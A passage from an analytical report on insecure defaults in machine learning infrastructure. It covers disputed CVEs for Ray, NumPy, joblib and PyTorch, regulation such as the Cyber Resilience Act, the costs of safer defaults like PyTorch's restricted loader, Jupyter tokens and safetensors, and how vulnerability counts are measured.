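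Operators can still turn off the login, but they must do so on every machine, and Ray then logs a warning that anyone who can reach its ports can run code. The login token never expires, and Ray stores it unencrypted in a file. Anyone who can read the traffic can also steal the token unless the operator adds encryption. Anyscale therefore continues to recommend network isolation.

Ray's maintainers did accept the browser attack, CVE-2025-62593, as a vulnerability, because it got around a protection they had meant to provide. PyTorch accepted CVE-2025-32434, a way around its restricted model loader, for the same reason. But Saglam points out that a token would also have stopped the browser attack, because a malicious page can't read or guess it. The lack of a login, which Anyscale said was not a vulnerability, therefore helped make the browser attack dangerous.

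### What databases and scanners do with the entry

Members of the CVE Program must show the disputed tag and the explanation when they display a record. Many scanners draw on other databases, which handle the tag differently. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* has a "Disputed" label at the top. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* marks the entry as disputed but still gives it a severity of 9.8 out of 10. Tenable, which makes scanners, repeats Anyscale's objection in the description on its *CVE-2023-48022* page.

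Oligo reported that some scanners left the entry out because of the tag, so operators who relied on them received no alert. Operators using a different scanner might have received a critical alert. Red Hat opened a high-severity ticket, *CVE-2023-48022 ray* (2025), in August 2025, more than 20 months after MITRE published the record.

Errors in the data may matter as much as the tag. MITRE's original record gives no product or version in the fields that scanners read. CISA later added Ray 2.6.3 and 2.8.0, the two versions Bishop Fox had tested. A scanner that looked only for those versions would stop flagging Ray after an upgrade to 2.9, which also lacked a login.

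CISA also classified the missing login as a way to make a server send requests, which is actually what the companion flaw does. Bishop Fox had accidentally swapped the two identifiers in its original post and corrected them on 4 December 2023, so the misclassification probably comes from that mistake. Red Hat's *CVE-2023-48022* attributes the flaw to "insufficient input validation", although the job service would run a stranger's code even if every request were valid. An operator relying on these pages could easily look for the wrong remedy.

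The dispute may also affect how urgently organisations respond. *anyscale ray Vulnerabilities*, a summary of Ray's seven CVEs, lists only one as being in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. That one is the browser attack, for which federal agencies had a three-day deadline. They had no such deadline for the missing login, which has a longer record of exploitation.

### Disputed entries for loaders

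Several disputed entries concern pickle. In each, a researcher showed that a function could run code from a malicious file or message, and somebody replied that this was a known property of the function.

NumPy, the usual Python library for numerical arrays, stores arrays of arbitrary Python objects as pickles, and its loading function used to open them by default. CVE-2019-6446 covers this behaviour in versions before 1.16.3. According to the CVE record, third parties dispute it because the behaviour might have legitimate uses, such as loading arrays of objects from trusted and authenticated sources. NumPy's developers nevertheless changed the default in 1.16.3, so users now have to enable pickle loading explicitly.

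CVE-2020-13092 concerns scikit-learn, a popular library for conventional machine learning. Its users often save models with joblib, a separate package whose `joblib.load` function relies on pickle. The CVE is disputed on the grounds that the documentation already describes the function as unsafe, so users are responsible for using it safely. This is the clearest statement of the maintainers' position in any of these records.

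joblib has an entry of its own, CVE-2024-34997, for a component that reads arrays. Its supplier objects that the component is used only for caching trusted content. A cache stores results so that a program needn't calculate them again, and an attacker who can alter its files already has some access to the machine. That is a good reason to treat the flaw as minor on a personal computer, but a cache on a disk that several people share is a different matter.

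CVE-2024-48063, the PyTorch report that Debian called a "non issue", involves remote modules. These let a process create part of a model on another machine and use it remotely, which requires the two machines to exchange Python objects. According to the CVE record, multiple parties dispute the report because this is intended behaviour in PyTorch's distributed computing.

### The maintainers' case

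Maintainers argue that a program is not vulnerable just because it does what it was built to do. Ray exists to run code that people submit, and `joblib.load` exists to rebuild Python objects. If a program's main function counts as a vulnerability, every command line and programming language is vulnerable too. An operator can clear an ordinary CVE by installing a fixed version, but a CVE for intended behaviour has no fixed version, so the warning returns with every scan until somebody suppresses it. People who get used to suppressing warnings may miss a real vulnerability.

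Every entry also creates work. The maintainer of curl, a data transfer program that runs on an enormous number of devices, writes in *a CVE dispute* (daniel.haxx.se) that each curl CVE sets off work for security teams all over the world, which curl's developers never see. curl is its own CNA, and in February 2026 it faced its first dispute in that role, after it declined to assign an identifier to a reported problem that a researcher thought should have one.

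Bad reports have made maintainers warier. A participant on an Openwall mailing list (2025) blamed these reports on bounties and the incentive to "file a CVE for your CV", and suggested a separate category for problems that users should know about but don't merit a full CVE. JFrog's *Vulnerability or not a Vulnerability* (2026) describes how AI has increased the number of plausible but wrong reports, which led curl to end its bug bounty. The CVE Board has discussed a marker, separate from the disputed tag, to show whether anyone has validated a report.

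These complaints are fair, but they don't apply well to Ray, because everybody agreed that an attacker could do what Bishop Fox described. The disputed tag covers both accurate reports about intended behaviour and claims that nobody can reproduce. A validation marker would help readers tell them apart.

### The researchers' case

Researchers can accept the maintainers' account of a feature's purpose and still object to its design. SSH also lets users run commands on another machine, but it authenticates them first. Everyone agreed that Ray's feature was legitimate, and the question was whether strangers should be able to use it.

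On this view, a design is flawed if its developers can foresee that many people will misuse it, the misuse does serious harm, and a reasonable change would prevent it. By 2023 the misuse was easy to foresee because tens of thousands of operators had already exposed MongoDB databases. Redis's protected mode had also shown that a new default could keep strangers out. NIST lists "incorrect trust assumptions" among the causes of vulnerabilities, which also supports the researchers.

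Operators also need some way to learn about dangerous documented behaviour. A CVE can reach anyone who runs a vulnerability scanner, including operators who never open the page with the maintainer's warning. If documenting a behaviour were enough to keep it out of the CVE catalogue, maintainers could have any flaw treated as a feature just by describing it.

This argument depends on developers having a reasonable change to make, which is not always the case. NumPy could add a safe default because most arrays contain only numbers. joblib had no equally simple option in 2020, because a scikit-learn model is a collection of Python objects and users needed some way to save it. Calling the loader defective would not have given them a safer way to save models. Researchers have a stronger case when a safer design already exists, as it did for logins.

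### The operators' case

Many operators never see the warning. An operator who installs vLLM may get Ray with it, to run it across several machines, and has no particular reason to read Ray's security page. Another may use a cluster that a colleague built from somebody else's template. Saglam advises operators to search container images and deployment templates for a setting that opens Ray's dashboard to every network interface, which implies that people inherit the setting without choosing it.

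Ray's documentation describes the duties of developers and platform providers. In a large company, these may be different people, and the platform team can be expected to know about firewalls. The hospital analyst in the Dask example has both roles but just wants to finish an analysis, and may not think a warning addressed to platform providers applies to them.

Even a careful reader may not know how to follow the documentation. Google Cloud quotes the advice to enforce security outside the cluster, asks "but how do you actually harden it?", and then offers a guide for its own platform. A security engineer can act on a sentence about a "controlled network", but other readers have to work out which ports to block and how to test the result.

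This argument is strong when it comes from individuals and small teams, but much less convincing from a company that processes customers' data on a large cluster. Such a company has the resources to find out what it has installed, and its customers would not accept failure to read the documentation as an excuse.

### Three tests

To sort these cases, it helps to ask whether the risk was documented, whether the dangerous behaviour was the default, and whether the operator could have removed it while still using the software.

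| Case | Documented? | Default? | Could the operator remove it? | CVE status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray without a login, before 2.52.0 | Yes, more precisely from March 2024 | Yes | Not within Ray, only with a proxy or network controls | Disputed |
| Ray 2.52.0 with its login off | Yes, though the announcement said "opt-out" | Yes | Yes, with a setting and a shared token | Rejected |
| Ray's faulty browser check | No | Yes | Not until the fix | Accepted |
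| NumPy's loader | Yes | Yes, until 1.16.3 | Yes, with one argument | Disputed |
| scikit-learn models in joblib | Yes | Yes | Only by refusing the file or using another format | Disputed |
| joblib's cache | For loading files in general | Only in programs that use the cache | Yes, by controlling who can write to it | Disputed |
| PyTorch's remote modules | Yes, in its later security policy | Only after the user starts distributed features | Only by isolating the network | Disputed |

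Whether a danger was documented largely explains its CVE status, since the one accepted entry is also the only danger that users were not warned about. But documentation is a poor guide to responsibility, because nearly all the dangers were documented, including some where the maintainers later decided they should change the default.

Operators bear most of the responsibility for joblib's cache, because they choose to use it and can decide who writes to it. NumPy users could easily have avoided the danger, but only if they knew about the `allow_pickle` argument, so a safer default was the better solution. The maintainers' position is weakest for Ray before version 2.52.0, because the danger was there from the start and operators had no login to turn on, even if they had read the documentation carefully.

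Responsibility is harder to assign for PyTorch's remote modules. Nobody runs them by accident, and a team that trains models on several machines is more likely to have a private network. But once they are running, users have no more control over who can connect than Ray's users had.

### Shared responsibility in the cloud

Cloud companies deal with the same problem through shared responsibility, which divides security duties between the provider and the customer. AWS describes its part as security "of" the cloud, meaning buildings, hardware and the software that separates customers from one another. Customers handle security "in" the cloud, which on a rented virtual machine includes operating system updates, firewall rules and any programs they install. With a managed database, AWS also looks after the operating system and the database software.

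Cloud providers give customers the means to do their share of the security work. A virtual machine comes with a firewall they can configure and accounts they can restrict, and customers also have a contract and a support contact. Ray's division of duties looks similar, but someone who downloads it gets no contract or support contact, and until late 2025 had to use other software to require a login.

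Platform companies such as Red Hat have taken over some of this work, which is sensible because a company that runs thousands of clusters can solve the problem once. This doesn't help people who install the free version themselves, and they are the least likely to have a security team.

### Secure by Design

By contrast, CISA asks software manufacturers to take responsibility for their customers' security in its *Secure by Design* guidance, first published with agencies from other countries in April 2023. It says they should provide important protections, such as logins, at no extra charge and turn them on by default.

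In its guidance, CISA criticises hardening guides, the long lists of steps that customers must follow to make a product safe. It would prefer products to start in a safe state and come with "loosening guides", which explain which protections a customer could relax and at what risk. Ray's old security page was a hardening guide. Its documentation for version 2.61 is closer to a loosening guide, since it explains how to turn the login off and what strangers could then do.

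By CISA's principles, Anyscale should have added the login long before 2025. But the guidance is voluntary and aimed at software companies. The US government's *National Cybersecurity Strategy* of March 2023 also argued that responsibility should not fall on the open-source developer when a company builds their component into a commercial product. A volunteer who publishes a loader is in a different position from a company that earns money from a cluster tool.

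### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, makes a similar distinction for software and connected devices that businesses supply on the EU market. Manufacturers must assess the risks of a product's intended purpose and of its reasonably foreseeable use. Based on that assessment, they must supply the product with a secure default configuration and protect it against unauthorised access. Stating that a product belongs on a private network would therefore not be enough if the manufacturer could reasonably expect people to put it somewhere else.

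The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024. Under its timetable, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting since 11 September 2026, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most other requirements, including secure defaults, apply from 11 December 2027. Products already on the market by then are exempt from those requirements unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them, but the reporting duty still covers them.

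The Act has its own definition of a vulnerability, which covers any weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. A manufacturer could not avoid the question of whether its product has one merely because a CNA had tagged a CVE entry as disputed or withdrawn it. Lawyers could still argue about whether an intended feature is a weakness.

Open-source software gets different treatment depending on who supplies it and why:

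- **Volunteers and other non-commercial developers.** The Act generally doesn't cover free software that its developers supply outside a commercial activity. Someone who publishes an inference server as a hobby has no duty to add a login.
- **Open-source software stewards.** These are organisations, such as foundations, that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. They must have a documented security policy and cooperate with the authorities. They also have some reporting duties, depending on their involvement in development, but they don't face fines under the Act.
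- **Manufacturers.** A company that sells a product is responsible for all of it, including open-source components. It must take care when choosing them, and report any vulnerability it finds in a component to that component's maintainer.

The PyTorch Foundation, which hosts PyTorch, vLLM and now Ray, would probably count as a steward. A company that sells a product containing Ray would be a manufacturer, and from December 2027 would have to make the finished product secure by default. Anyscale is harder to classify because it contributes to free software and also makes money from a hosted version of it.

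This division answers the objection that volunteers owe their users nothing, because it puts the heaviest duties on companies that profit from the software. It also gives those companies a reason to pay for safer defaults in the projects they use, which would usually be cheaper than fixing each product separately. The hospital analyst who downloads Dask for free would benefit only if such a company contributed its improvements to the public version.

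## Whether safer defaults cost users too much

Maintainers often object that a safer setting would break people's work. Researchers keep years of saved models and old scripts that nobody maintains. An update that stops these from working is certain to do harm, whereas an attack might never come. PyTorch, NumPy and Jupyter have each changed a dangerous default, so their experience is a good test of this objection.

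Safer defaults can create both one-time work and lasting inconvenience. The migration work ends once people have edited their scripts or converted their files, but inconveniences such as slower loading or an extra step at login recur every time someone uses the tool.

### PyTorch's restricted loader

PyTorch introduced its restricted loader in version 1.13, in late 2022. Developers had to turn it on by setting `weights_only` to true, so anyone who didn't know about the option still got ordinary pickle loading. Starting with version 2.4, PyTorch warned users that the default would change. The change reached test builds in November 2024 and version 2.6 in early 2025, a little over two years after the option appeared and more than three years after Trail of Bits reported its concerns.

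In *BC-Breaking Change*, the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki told users that files holding only a dictionary of ordinary tensors should load as before. Files that stored a whole model as a Python object would fail to load, but PyTorch already advised against saving models that way. Files with NumPy arrays or customised tensors would load only after the user approved the extra classes and functions, and the error message would explain how.

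The same notice cites an attack by an intern at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, as a reason for the change. The intern targeted a large training cluster, partly by hiding code in checkpoints, the files that save a training run's progress. A firewall and the advice to load only colleagues' files offer little protection against an insider.

### What broke

Many developers first noticed the change when a program stopped working. *Fix torch checkpoint loading*, by ahmetozer27, reproduces the error from Bark, a program that generates speech. PyTorch's error message lists two remedies. Users can set `weights_only` to false, which will probably work but may let the file run code, so they should do it only if they trust the source. Or they can follow separate instructions for loading the file with the restriction on. ahmetozer27 chose the first remedy, which takes one small edit.

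vviitani-amd also proposed turning off the restriction in fairseq, a toolkit for language and speech models, so that it would keep working as before. When zhengruifeng (2025) made a similar edit to Apache Spark, a system for processing large datasets, a reviewer asked whether it was necessary and quoted PyTorch's rule against loading untrusted files this way. zhengruifeng pointed out that earlier versions of PyTorch had used that setting by default. Spark's developers accepted the edit in September 2025.

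These edits remove little protection from a program that loads only files its own developers published, unless somebody replaces those files. They are riskier in a library that turns off the restriction for any file its users choose, as flair did, because those users may think PyTorch's new default protects them.

By contrast, *Use weights_only for torch.load checkpoints* switched two programs in onnxruntime, Microsoft's software for running models, to the restricted loader. It sets the option explicitly, which also helps people with older versions of PyTorch, where the default is unsafe.

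The restricted loader would block models in 219 popular repositories, which had 79.6 million downloads in a month, according to Kellas and colleagues. But only 36 different classes and functions, many from major libraries such as NumPy and transformers, caused all these failures. PyTorch's maintainers could review those 36 once and approve the harmless ones, which would be much more efficient than asking every user to do it. Some may turn out to be unsafe, so some models might still be blocked.

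Nobody knows how many attacks the new default has stopped, but it protects people who have never heard of `weights_only`, as long as the library they use hasn't turned it off.

### When a safe setting isn't safe

In April 2025, the restricted loader was found to have a flaw rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) reports that in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, a malicious file could run code even with `weights_only` set to true. PyTorch could pass certain files to a second loader that didn't apply the restriction. Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw.

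The flaw was worst for careful users. In the advisory reproduced in Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434*, Ji'an Zhou, who found the flaw, argued that people who knew pickle's risks would turn on the restriction because PyTorch's documentation called it safe. Some of them may then have loaded strangers' files that they would otherwise have refused.

A second flaw became public in January 2026. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026), a malicious file could corrupt the program's memory through the restricted loader and might then run code. PyTorch fixed this in version 2.10.0, but Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* still lists the PyTorch 2.6.0 package in one Debian release as vulnerable, so operators with that package are exposed even with the safer default.

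Keras, a library for building neural networks, has had more trouble. A Keras model can include a "Lambda layer", which holds arbitrary Python code. Keras's safe mode is supposed to stop this code from running when someone loads a model. In March 2025, JFrog (2025) published a way around safe mode that another researcher had found independently. OSV's *GHSA-c9rc-mg46-23w3* (2025), published that August, describes how an attacker could get around an earlier fix by misusing Keras's built-in functions. *CVE-2025-8747* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists versions 3.0.0 to 3.10.0 as affected.

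A third flaw followed in September. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-9906* (2025) explains that a model file could contain a setting that switched safe mode off, and then the code that safe mode was meant to block. This is a more basic mistake than overlooking a dangerous function, because the program took its security setting from the untrusted file.

These cases support the warning from Python's developers that unreliable protection gives people false confidence. But removing the protection would let through the attacks it does stop. In PyTorch's case, people who used the old default were no safer than people with the faulty restriction, since ordinary pickle attacks already worked on them. The faulty restriction did extra harm only if someone trusted it and loaded a file they would otherwise have avoided.

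Describing the new default more modestly would reduce that harm. mikaylagawarecki said only that it should "incrementally improve" safety, which is more accurate than calling it safe.

### NumPy's change in 2019

NumPy offered a safer option for three and a half years before making it the default. Version 1.10.0, announced in October 2015 (Harris, 2015, *Numpy 1.10.0 release*), let users refuse pickled data by setting `allow_pickle` to false, but the default remained true. A comment in Red Hat's *CVE-2019-6446 numpy* (2019) points out that the documentation for that version warned that loading pickled data could run code.

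The CVE entry appeared on 16 January 2019, according to OSV's *CVE-2019-6446* (2019). On NumPy's issue tracker, a participant who favoured the safer default worried about annoying "all those scientists just sharing some data in the lab". Older versions of NumPy also lacked the `allow_pickle` argument, so programs that had to support both old and new versions would need extra code. Another participant thought it was wrong to call the behaviour a vulnerability when the function worked as documented.

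Participants first discussed adding a warning in version 1.17 and changing the default a release or two later. But one explained that once a CVE exists, Linux distributions have to act on it whether or not there is a bug. NumPy then changed the default in version 1.16.3, in April 2019, in response to the CVE, according to its release notes. Harris's *NumPy 1.16.3 release* lists the new default as a bug fix, although some participants had insisted that there was no bug.

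The change broke some beginners' exercises because some of the TensorFlow and Keras functions that download practice datasets stopped working. *Fix tf.keras.dataset.mnist/reuters np v1.16.3* (Tang, 2019) allowed pickles again in TensorFlow's loader for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. This was low-risk because TensorFlow downloads the file from a fixed address and has a checksum to verify it. Some users chose a cruder repair, temporarily replacing NumPy's loading function with one that always allowed pickles.

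A user of NVIDIA's version of TensorFlow reported in *Update to tensorflow?* that NumPy's change had broken it. The user spent a couple of days getting a working installation, though they also blamed poor instructions. That is a lot of time for one person to lose, and many others probably lost an hour or two.

The benefit is harder to estimate. Red Hat thought serious harm was unlikely because an attacker would need a web service that passed untrusted data to NumPy's loading function, and a brief search of the packages Red Hat supported found none. But the software company Nexedi had code that passed any text it received to that function. After the discussion began, Nexedi's developers disabled pickles in that code while waiting for NumPy's default to change. The new default also protects developers who never followed the discussion.

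### Jupyter's token login

Jupyter is the best case for judging whether a default made users safer, because researchers can count unprotected servers from outside. Anyone who can reach a Jupyter Notebook server that requires no login can run code on the machine. In version 4.3, released in December 2016, the server began creating a random token at each start and refusing anyone without it.

Jupyter's developers tried to keep the token from inconveniencing users. According to Jupyter's changelog, the program passes the token to the browser it opens, so most people never have to type it. Someone who switches browsers, or starts the server without opening one, has to paste in a link containing the token.

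Bussonnier (2016) wrote in *Jupyter Weekly Summary (2016, Week 51)* that the transition was "not as smooth as planned". The team had not found a technical way to make it easier without weakening security, but planned clearer explanations in the next release. Computing centres also had to adapt. The developers of a web portal described in *MIT SuperCloud Portal Workspace* (2017) were concerned that a future version of Jupyter might drop support for notebooks without a login.

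The number of open servers kept rising at first. The security company DataGravity found 481 on the internet in December 2016 and 632 on 24 January 2017, according to Help Net Security's *Jupyter Notebook unwittingly opens huge server security hole*. This isn't surprising, because a new default doesn't protect people who haven't upgraded.

For *No Keys to the Kingdom Required* (2022), Karl, Musch and colleagues scanned the internet on 3 June 2021 for programs that let strangers run code or take control. They found 9,549 Jupyter Notebook servers, of which 313 (3.3%) had no login. That is about half of DataGravity's count, even though Jupyter had probably become much more popular by then, but the two searches used different methods.

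Hadoop, which never changed its default, did far worse, with 60.2% of its 923 visible servers unprotected. But Hadoop is a different kind of software, and people may expose it for different reasons. Zeppelin is a fairer comparison because it is a notebook program like Jupyter and, like Hadoop, had no login by default. Of its 1,033 visible servers, 7.9% were unprotected, more than twice Jupyter's share. This suggests that Jupyter's default helped, but much less than the Hadoop comparison implies.

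The same scan is the best evidence that users turn off inconvenient protections. Most of the unprotected Jupyter servers ran versions released shortly after the change, and those versions required a login unless somebody turned it off. Karl and colleagues found many complaints from people who could no longer open notebooks they had used for years. The accepted answer to one such question on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help one another, had more than 80,000 views. It explained how to remove the password and called this "very unsafe".

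Some of the people who removed the password may have known that their network was private, while others may have just wanted the error to go away. Nearly 97% of the visible servers still had a login. Some of their operators would have set a password anyway, but a protection can be worth having even if a few people disable it. Karl and colleagues also recorded 99 attacks in four weeks on an unprotected Jupyter Notebook server that they had set up as a trap.

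The token doesn't fully protect notebooks on a shared scientific cluster, because the default connection between the user's browser and the notebook isn't encrypted and someone on the network may be able to steal the token. *The SDSC Satellite Reverse Proxy Service for Launching Secure Jupyter Notebooks* (2025) describes the default way of starting a notebook as the easiest, most popular and least secure. Users can protect the connection themselves, but not all are willing to do the work. The San Diego Supercomputer Center therefore built a service that gives each user an encrypted link to paste into a browser, which takes hardly more effort than the insecure method.

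Developers sometimes give up security for convenience as well. *Exploring the Jupyter Ecosystem* found changes that relaxed security settings for people running a notebook alone, including one that hid warnings about missing encryption. Relaxed settings are reasonable on a private laptop, but many organisations run the same software on company networks or in the cloud.

### The move to safetensors

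Changing the default is harder for a model hub than for a program, because the old files belong to thousands of publishers. Hugging Face therefore built a tool that converts a PyTorch model to safetensors and sends the new file to the publisher for approval. Anyone can request a conversion, even of someone else's model.

*An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,032 repositories that were older than safetensors but still active in 2024. Of the 418 changes it found that added safetensors files, 95.7% came from the conversion tool, so almost all the publishers who adopted the format avoided converting their models by hand.

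Many other publishers ignored the tool's conversion requests. Across the whole site, 83.5% of requests were still open and publishers had accepted only 13.9%, while Hugging Face's own staff accepted 93%. Publishers accepted 12.7% of requests in 2023 and 30.6% in 2024, so resistance may have been weakening. Casey and colleagues suggest that publishers may not have trusted the format or the tool, but some had probably abandoned their models, especially where a stranger had asked for the conversion.

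In the discussions of these requests, publishers wanted to check that the new file gave the same results as the old one, and some reported files that were corrupt, wouldn't load or performed worse. The conversion service was also a security risk for a time. In February 2024, the security company HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could hijack the service, because it had to load the unsafe file before converting it.

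Converting a model to safetensors doesn't remove the danger if the old file stays in the repository. In Casey and colleagues' sample, 98.7% of the repositories that adopted safetensors kept their PyTorch files. Users whose software loads the PyTorch file when both are available get no protection.

*A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) found that 59% of 22,834 model files on Hugging Face used formats it classed as unsafe, including ONNX as well as pickle. In April 2026, Hugging Face called safetensors the default format on its site and said "tens of thousands of models" used it. That figure is hard to interpret because the site already had over 1.8 million models in 2025. Qin and colleagues' later count, which found few pickle models in popular new repositories, is better evidence that publishers have moved away from pickle.

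Hugging Face also gave up sole control of safetensors by transferring the trademark, code repository and governance to the Linux Foundation, and the project joined the PyTorch Foundation. Hugging Face's two main maintainers still lead the daily work. Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026) quotes one of them and a colleague describing the move as a step towards using a safe format everywhere by default. The maintainers are now working with PyTorch's developers on using safetensors within PyTorch, which could eventually make the safer format the natural choice for people who have never thought about it.

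### Migration costs and lasting costs

| Change | Delay | Migration cost | Lasting cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Over 2 years from option to default | Editing scripts or saving models again | Approving extra classes for unusual models |
| NumPy's refusal of pickles | 3.5 years from option to default, 3 months from the CVE | Editing programs that load Python objects | One extra argument when loading such objects |
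| Jupyter's token | Default changed in the month of DataGravity's report | Adapting portals and remote set-ups | Pasting a link in some cases |
| Hugging Face's move to safetensors | Format released in 2022, the site's default by April 2026 | Converting and testing models | Storing the model's structure separately |

Most of the visible breakage belongs in the third column. It came in a burst after each change, and the usual fix was one line of code. The lasting problems mainly affect people with unusual needs, such as those who store Python objects in NumPy arrays.

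Speed is a weak objection to safer model loading. PickleBall, the loader that Kellas and colleagues built, takes about 2.6% longer than ordinary pickle, which adds about a quarter of a second to a 10-second load.

Safetensors may even save time. One developer in Casey and colleagues' study said the main reason to use it was faster loading, not "precaution". However, Hugging Face's 2026 announcement gives no timings, and load times can be misleading. A program that maps a file from disk may not read all of it until it uses the numbers, so a short load time can leave out work that happens later. Load time also depends on whether the operating system already has the file in memory and whether the numbers have to be copied to a GPU.

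Confirmation prompts can be a more lasting nuisance. PyTorch's tool for loading models from online code repositories used to download and run code from an untrusted repository after only a warning. In version 2.11, the user has to confirm first, according to PyTorch's release notes. Confirming takes a few seconds for someone at a keyboard, but nobody is there to respond when a script runs overnight, so its developer has to decide in advance whether to trust the repository. People who often see the prompt may also stop reading it.

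These cases provide less evidence about cluster logins, because Jupyter can pass a token to a browser on the same machine, while Ray's token has to reach every machine in the cluster.

For file formats, the risk of breaking people's work justifies warnings and conversion tools but not years of delay, because people keep saving files in the old format and the eventual migration gets larger. When PyTorch's developers announced version 2.6, they called the new default both an important security improvement and a break in compatibility. If it had been the default in 1.13, two years' worth of models and scripts would never have depended on the old one.

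## Whether machine learning software is worse than comparable software

The six explanations assume that machine learning software is less secure than comparable software. This can mean that it contains more flaws, that its default settings are worse, or that its maintainers take longer to fix it. There is good evidence for worse defaults and weak evidence for slower fixes, but nobody has shown that the software contains more flaws. Safer defaults can be worthwhile even if all other software is just as insecure.

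### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison would pair each machine learning tool with an ordinary project of similar age, size and funding, written in the same languages and used in a similar way. Comparing vLLM with Django, for example, would mostly show the effects of age, because Django is much older. Language and funding matter too, since C++ programs are prone to memory errors that pure Python mostly avoids, and paid staff can deal with security reports that volunteers would have to leave. No published study seems to match projects in all these ways.

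The comparison also needs a measure that doesn't simply reflect how hard people looked for vulnerabilities. The number of CVEs, the most common measure, fails this test. Suppose, for example, that researchers have searched two young Python programs of the same size, an inference server and a program for sharing photo albums.

| Invented figures | Inference server | Photo albums |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of searching | 2,000 | 200 |
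| CVEs | 40 | 10 |
| CVEs per 100 hours | 2 | 5 |

The inference server has four times as many CVEs as the album program, but researchers found flaws in the album program two and a half times as fast. The rate can also mislead, because people find the easiest flaws first and then slow down. If 12 of the inference server's 40 flaws turned up in the first 200 hours, it did slightly worse than the album program, which had 10 after the same amount of work. A fair test would give equally skilled people equal time on each program. Hardly anyone records the hours spent looking for flaws in real projects.

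### How bounties change the count

huntr is a website that pays people to report flaws in open-source software. It covered all kinds of projects until Protect AI bought it in mid-2023 and turned it into a programme for AI and machine learning. Ayala and Garcia (2025), in *Poster*, a preliminary study of 6,427 huntr reports, note that the new bounties are higher than the old ones. Machine learning projects therefore gained a crowd of paid searchers just as other projects dropped out of the programme.

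This had a large effect on the totals. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, studied 529 flaws in 77 projects for building and running language models, and 348 of the flaws (66%) came from huntr, a bounty programme that most ordinary projects can't use. Some of these were also in other databases, so people might have reported them without a bounty, but the share is still large.

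People who look for flaws also concentrate on a few well-known tools. Dong and colleagues gathered 688 repositories of AI infrastructure, but the 251 public flaws in their study came from only 18 projects. The rest probably have flaws too, which likely went unreported because few people have looked for them.

Bounties attract bad reports as well as good ones. The Apache Software Foundation stopped accepting reports from huntr because "the volume exploded and the quality imploded", as it explains in *huntr.com discontinued*. Ordinary projects have the same problem. curl's maintainer estimated that fewer than 5% of the reports to its bounty programme in 2025 were legitimate, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). In Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026), Linux creator Linus Torvalds complains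 that different people find the same flaws with the same tools, causing "enormous duplication".

Bad reports can distort the figures. A report that nobody checks properly may add a nonexistent flaw to the count, and one that a maintainer rightly rejects can look like an unrepaired flaw. Real flaws may also get less attention. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026), a study of 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects, found that maintainers follow up less on reports of bugs that AI discovered.

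Counts that rely on NVD can also be too low. Of the machine learning CVEs in Ayala and Garcia's data, 44.4% were missing from NVD, partly because NIST stopped processing new entries for a time in 2024.

### Whether it has more flaws

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* compares 890 flaws in packages used by language-model projects with an earlier study of 1,396 vulnerability reports for Python packages in general. In the language-model group, 30.2% of the flaws were of high severity, compared with 25.4% in the general group. The median time to discovery was 56.2 months in the language-model group and 39 months in the general group.

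This is weak evidence of a gap because the groups are badly matched. TensorFlow, Django and Ansible account for 71% of the flaws in the language-model group. Django is a web framework and Ansible is a tool for managing servers, so much of the supposed machine learning group is ordinary software. The general study is also older, so it had less time to pick up flaws that stayed hidden for many years.

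The mix of flaws does seem to differ. Cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run a script in another visitor's browser, was the most common type in the general group but seventh in the language-model group, where the most common flaws let an attacker crash or stall a program. The difference probably reflects what the software does, since many Python packages are used to build websites.

Most flaws in machine learning software are familiar. Wang and colleagues classed 81.5% of the 529 flaws they examined as ordinary types. The largest group, at 22.9%, was path traversal, in which an attacker uses a specially written file name to reach files outside the intended folder.

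Only 28 of the 529 flaws involved unsafe deserialization when loading a model, and only four involved distributed training, though these areas cause the most concern in machine learning tools. Maintainers often oppose CVEs for such behaviour, so CVE counts largely omit the dangers that distinguish these tools from other software. Even if a study found that machine learning tools have fewer CVEs than similar software, an operator could learn little from it about whether Ray is safe to expose.

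Some people argue that the flaws are at least more severe. In Ayala and Garcia's data, 72.2% of the machine learning flaws were high or critical, compared with 24.6% of all NVD entries in 2022. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports 87.5% for servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to outside tools, but it covers only 24 flaws and warns that the sample depends on what people disclosed. The difference may be partly real, because these servers often have access to files and databases, so an ordinary mistake can do more harm. But bounty hunters have a reason to look for severe flaws and to describe their findings as severe.

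### What Scorecard adds

OpenSSF Scorecard scores development practices instead of counting flaws, so its results don't depend on how hard people have searched for flaws. One of its 18 criteria is whether the project has a security policy. If Scorecard can't verify a practice, it records −1, according to *On Categorizing Open Source Software Security Vulnerability Reporting Mechanisms on GitHub* (2025).

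In Kalu and colleagues' comparison, research software scored a point lower than Apache projects. Missing Scorecard results don't seem to explain the difference, because research projects run by a community or foundation had fewer of them (11%) than Apache projects (28%) and still scored slightly lower.

Research software is an imperfect proxy for machine learning tools, because it covers every discipline and many machine learning tools come from companies. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of Scorecard results for machine learning tools and matched projects outside machine learning. This would be one of the easiest gaps in the evidence to fill, because Scorecard runs automatically.

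Such a study would have to be careful with the security policy criterion. PyTorch, TensorFlow, vLLM, Ray and llama.cpp would probably do well on it because they all have a policy. But a project can follow good practice by documenting a default that is itself bad, as several of these do.

### Whether its defaults are worse

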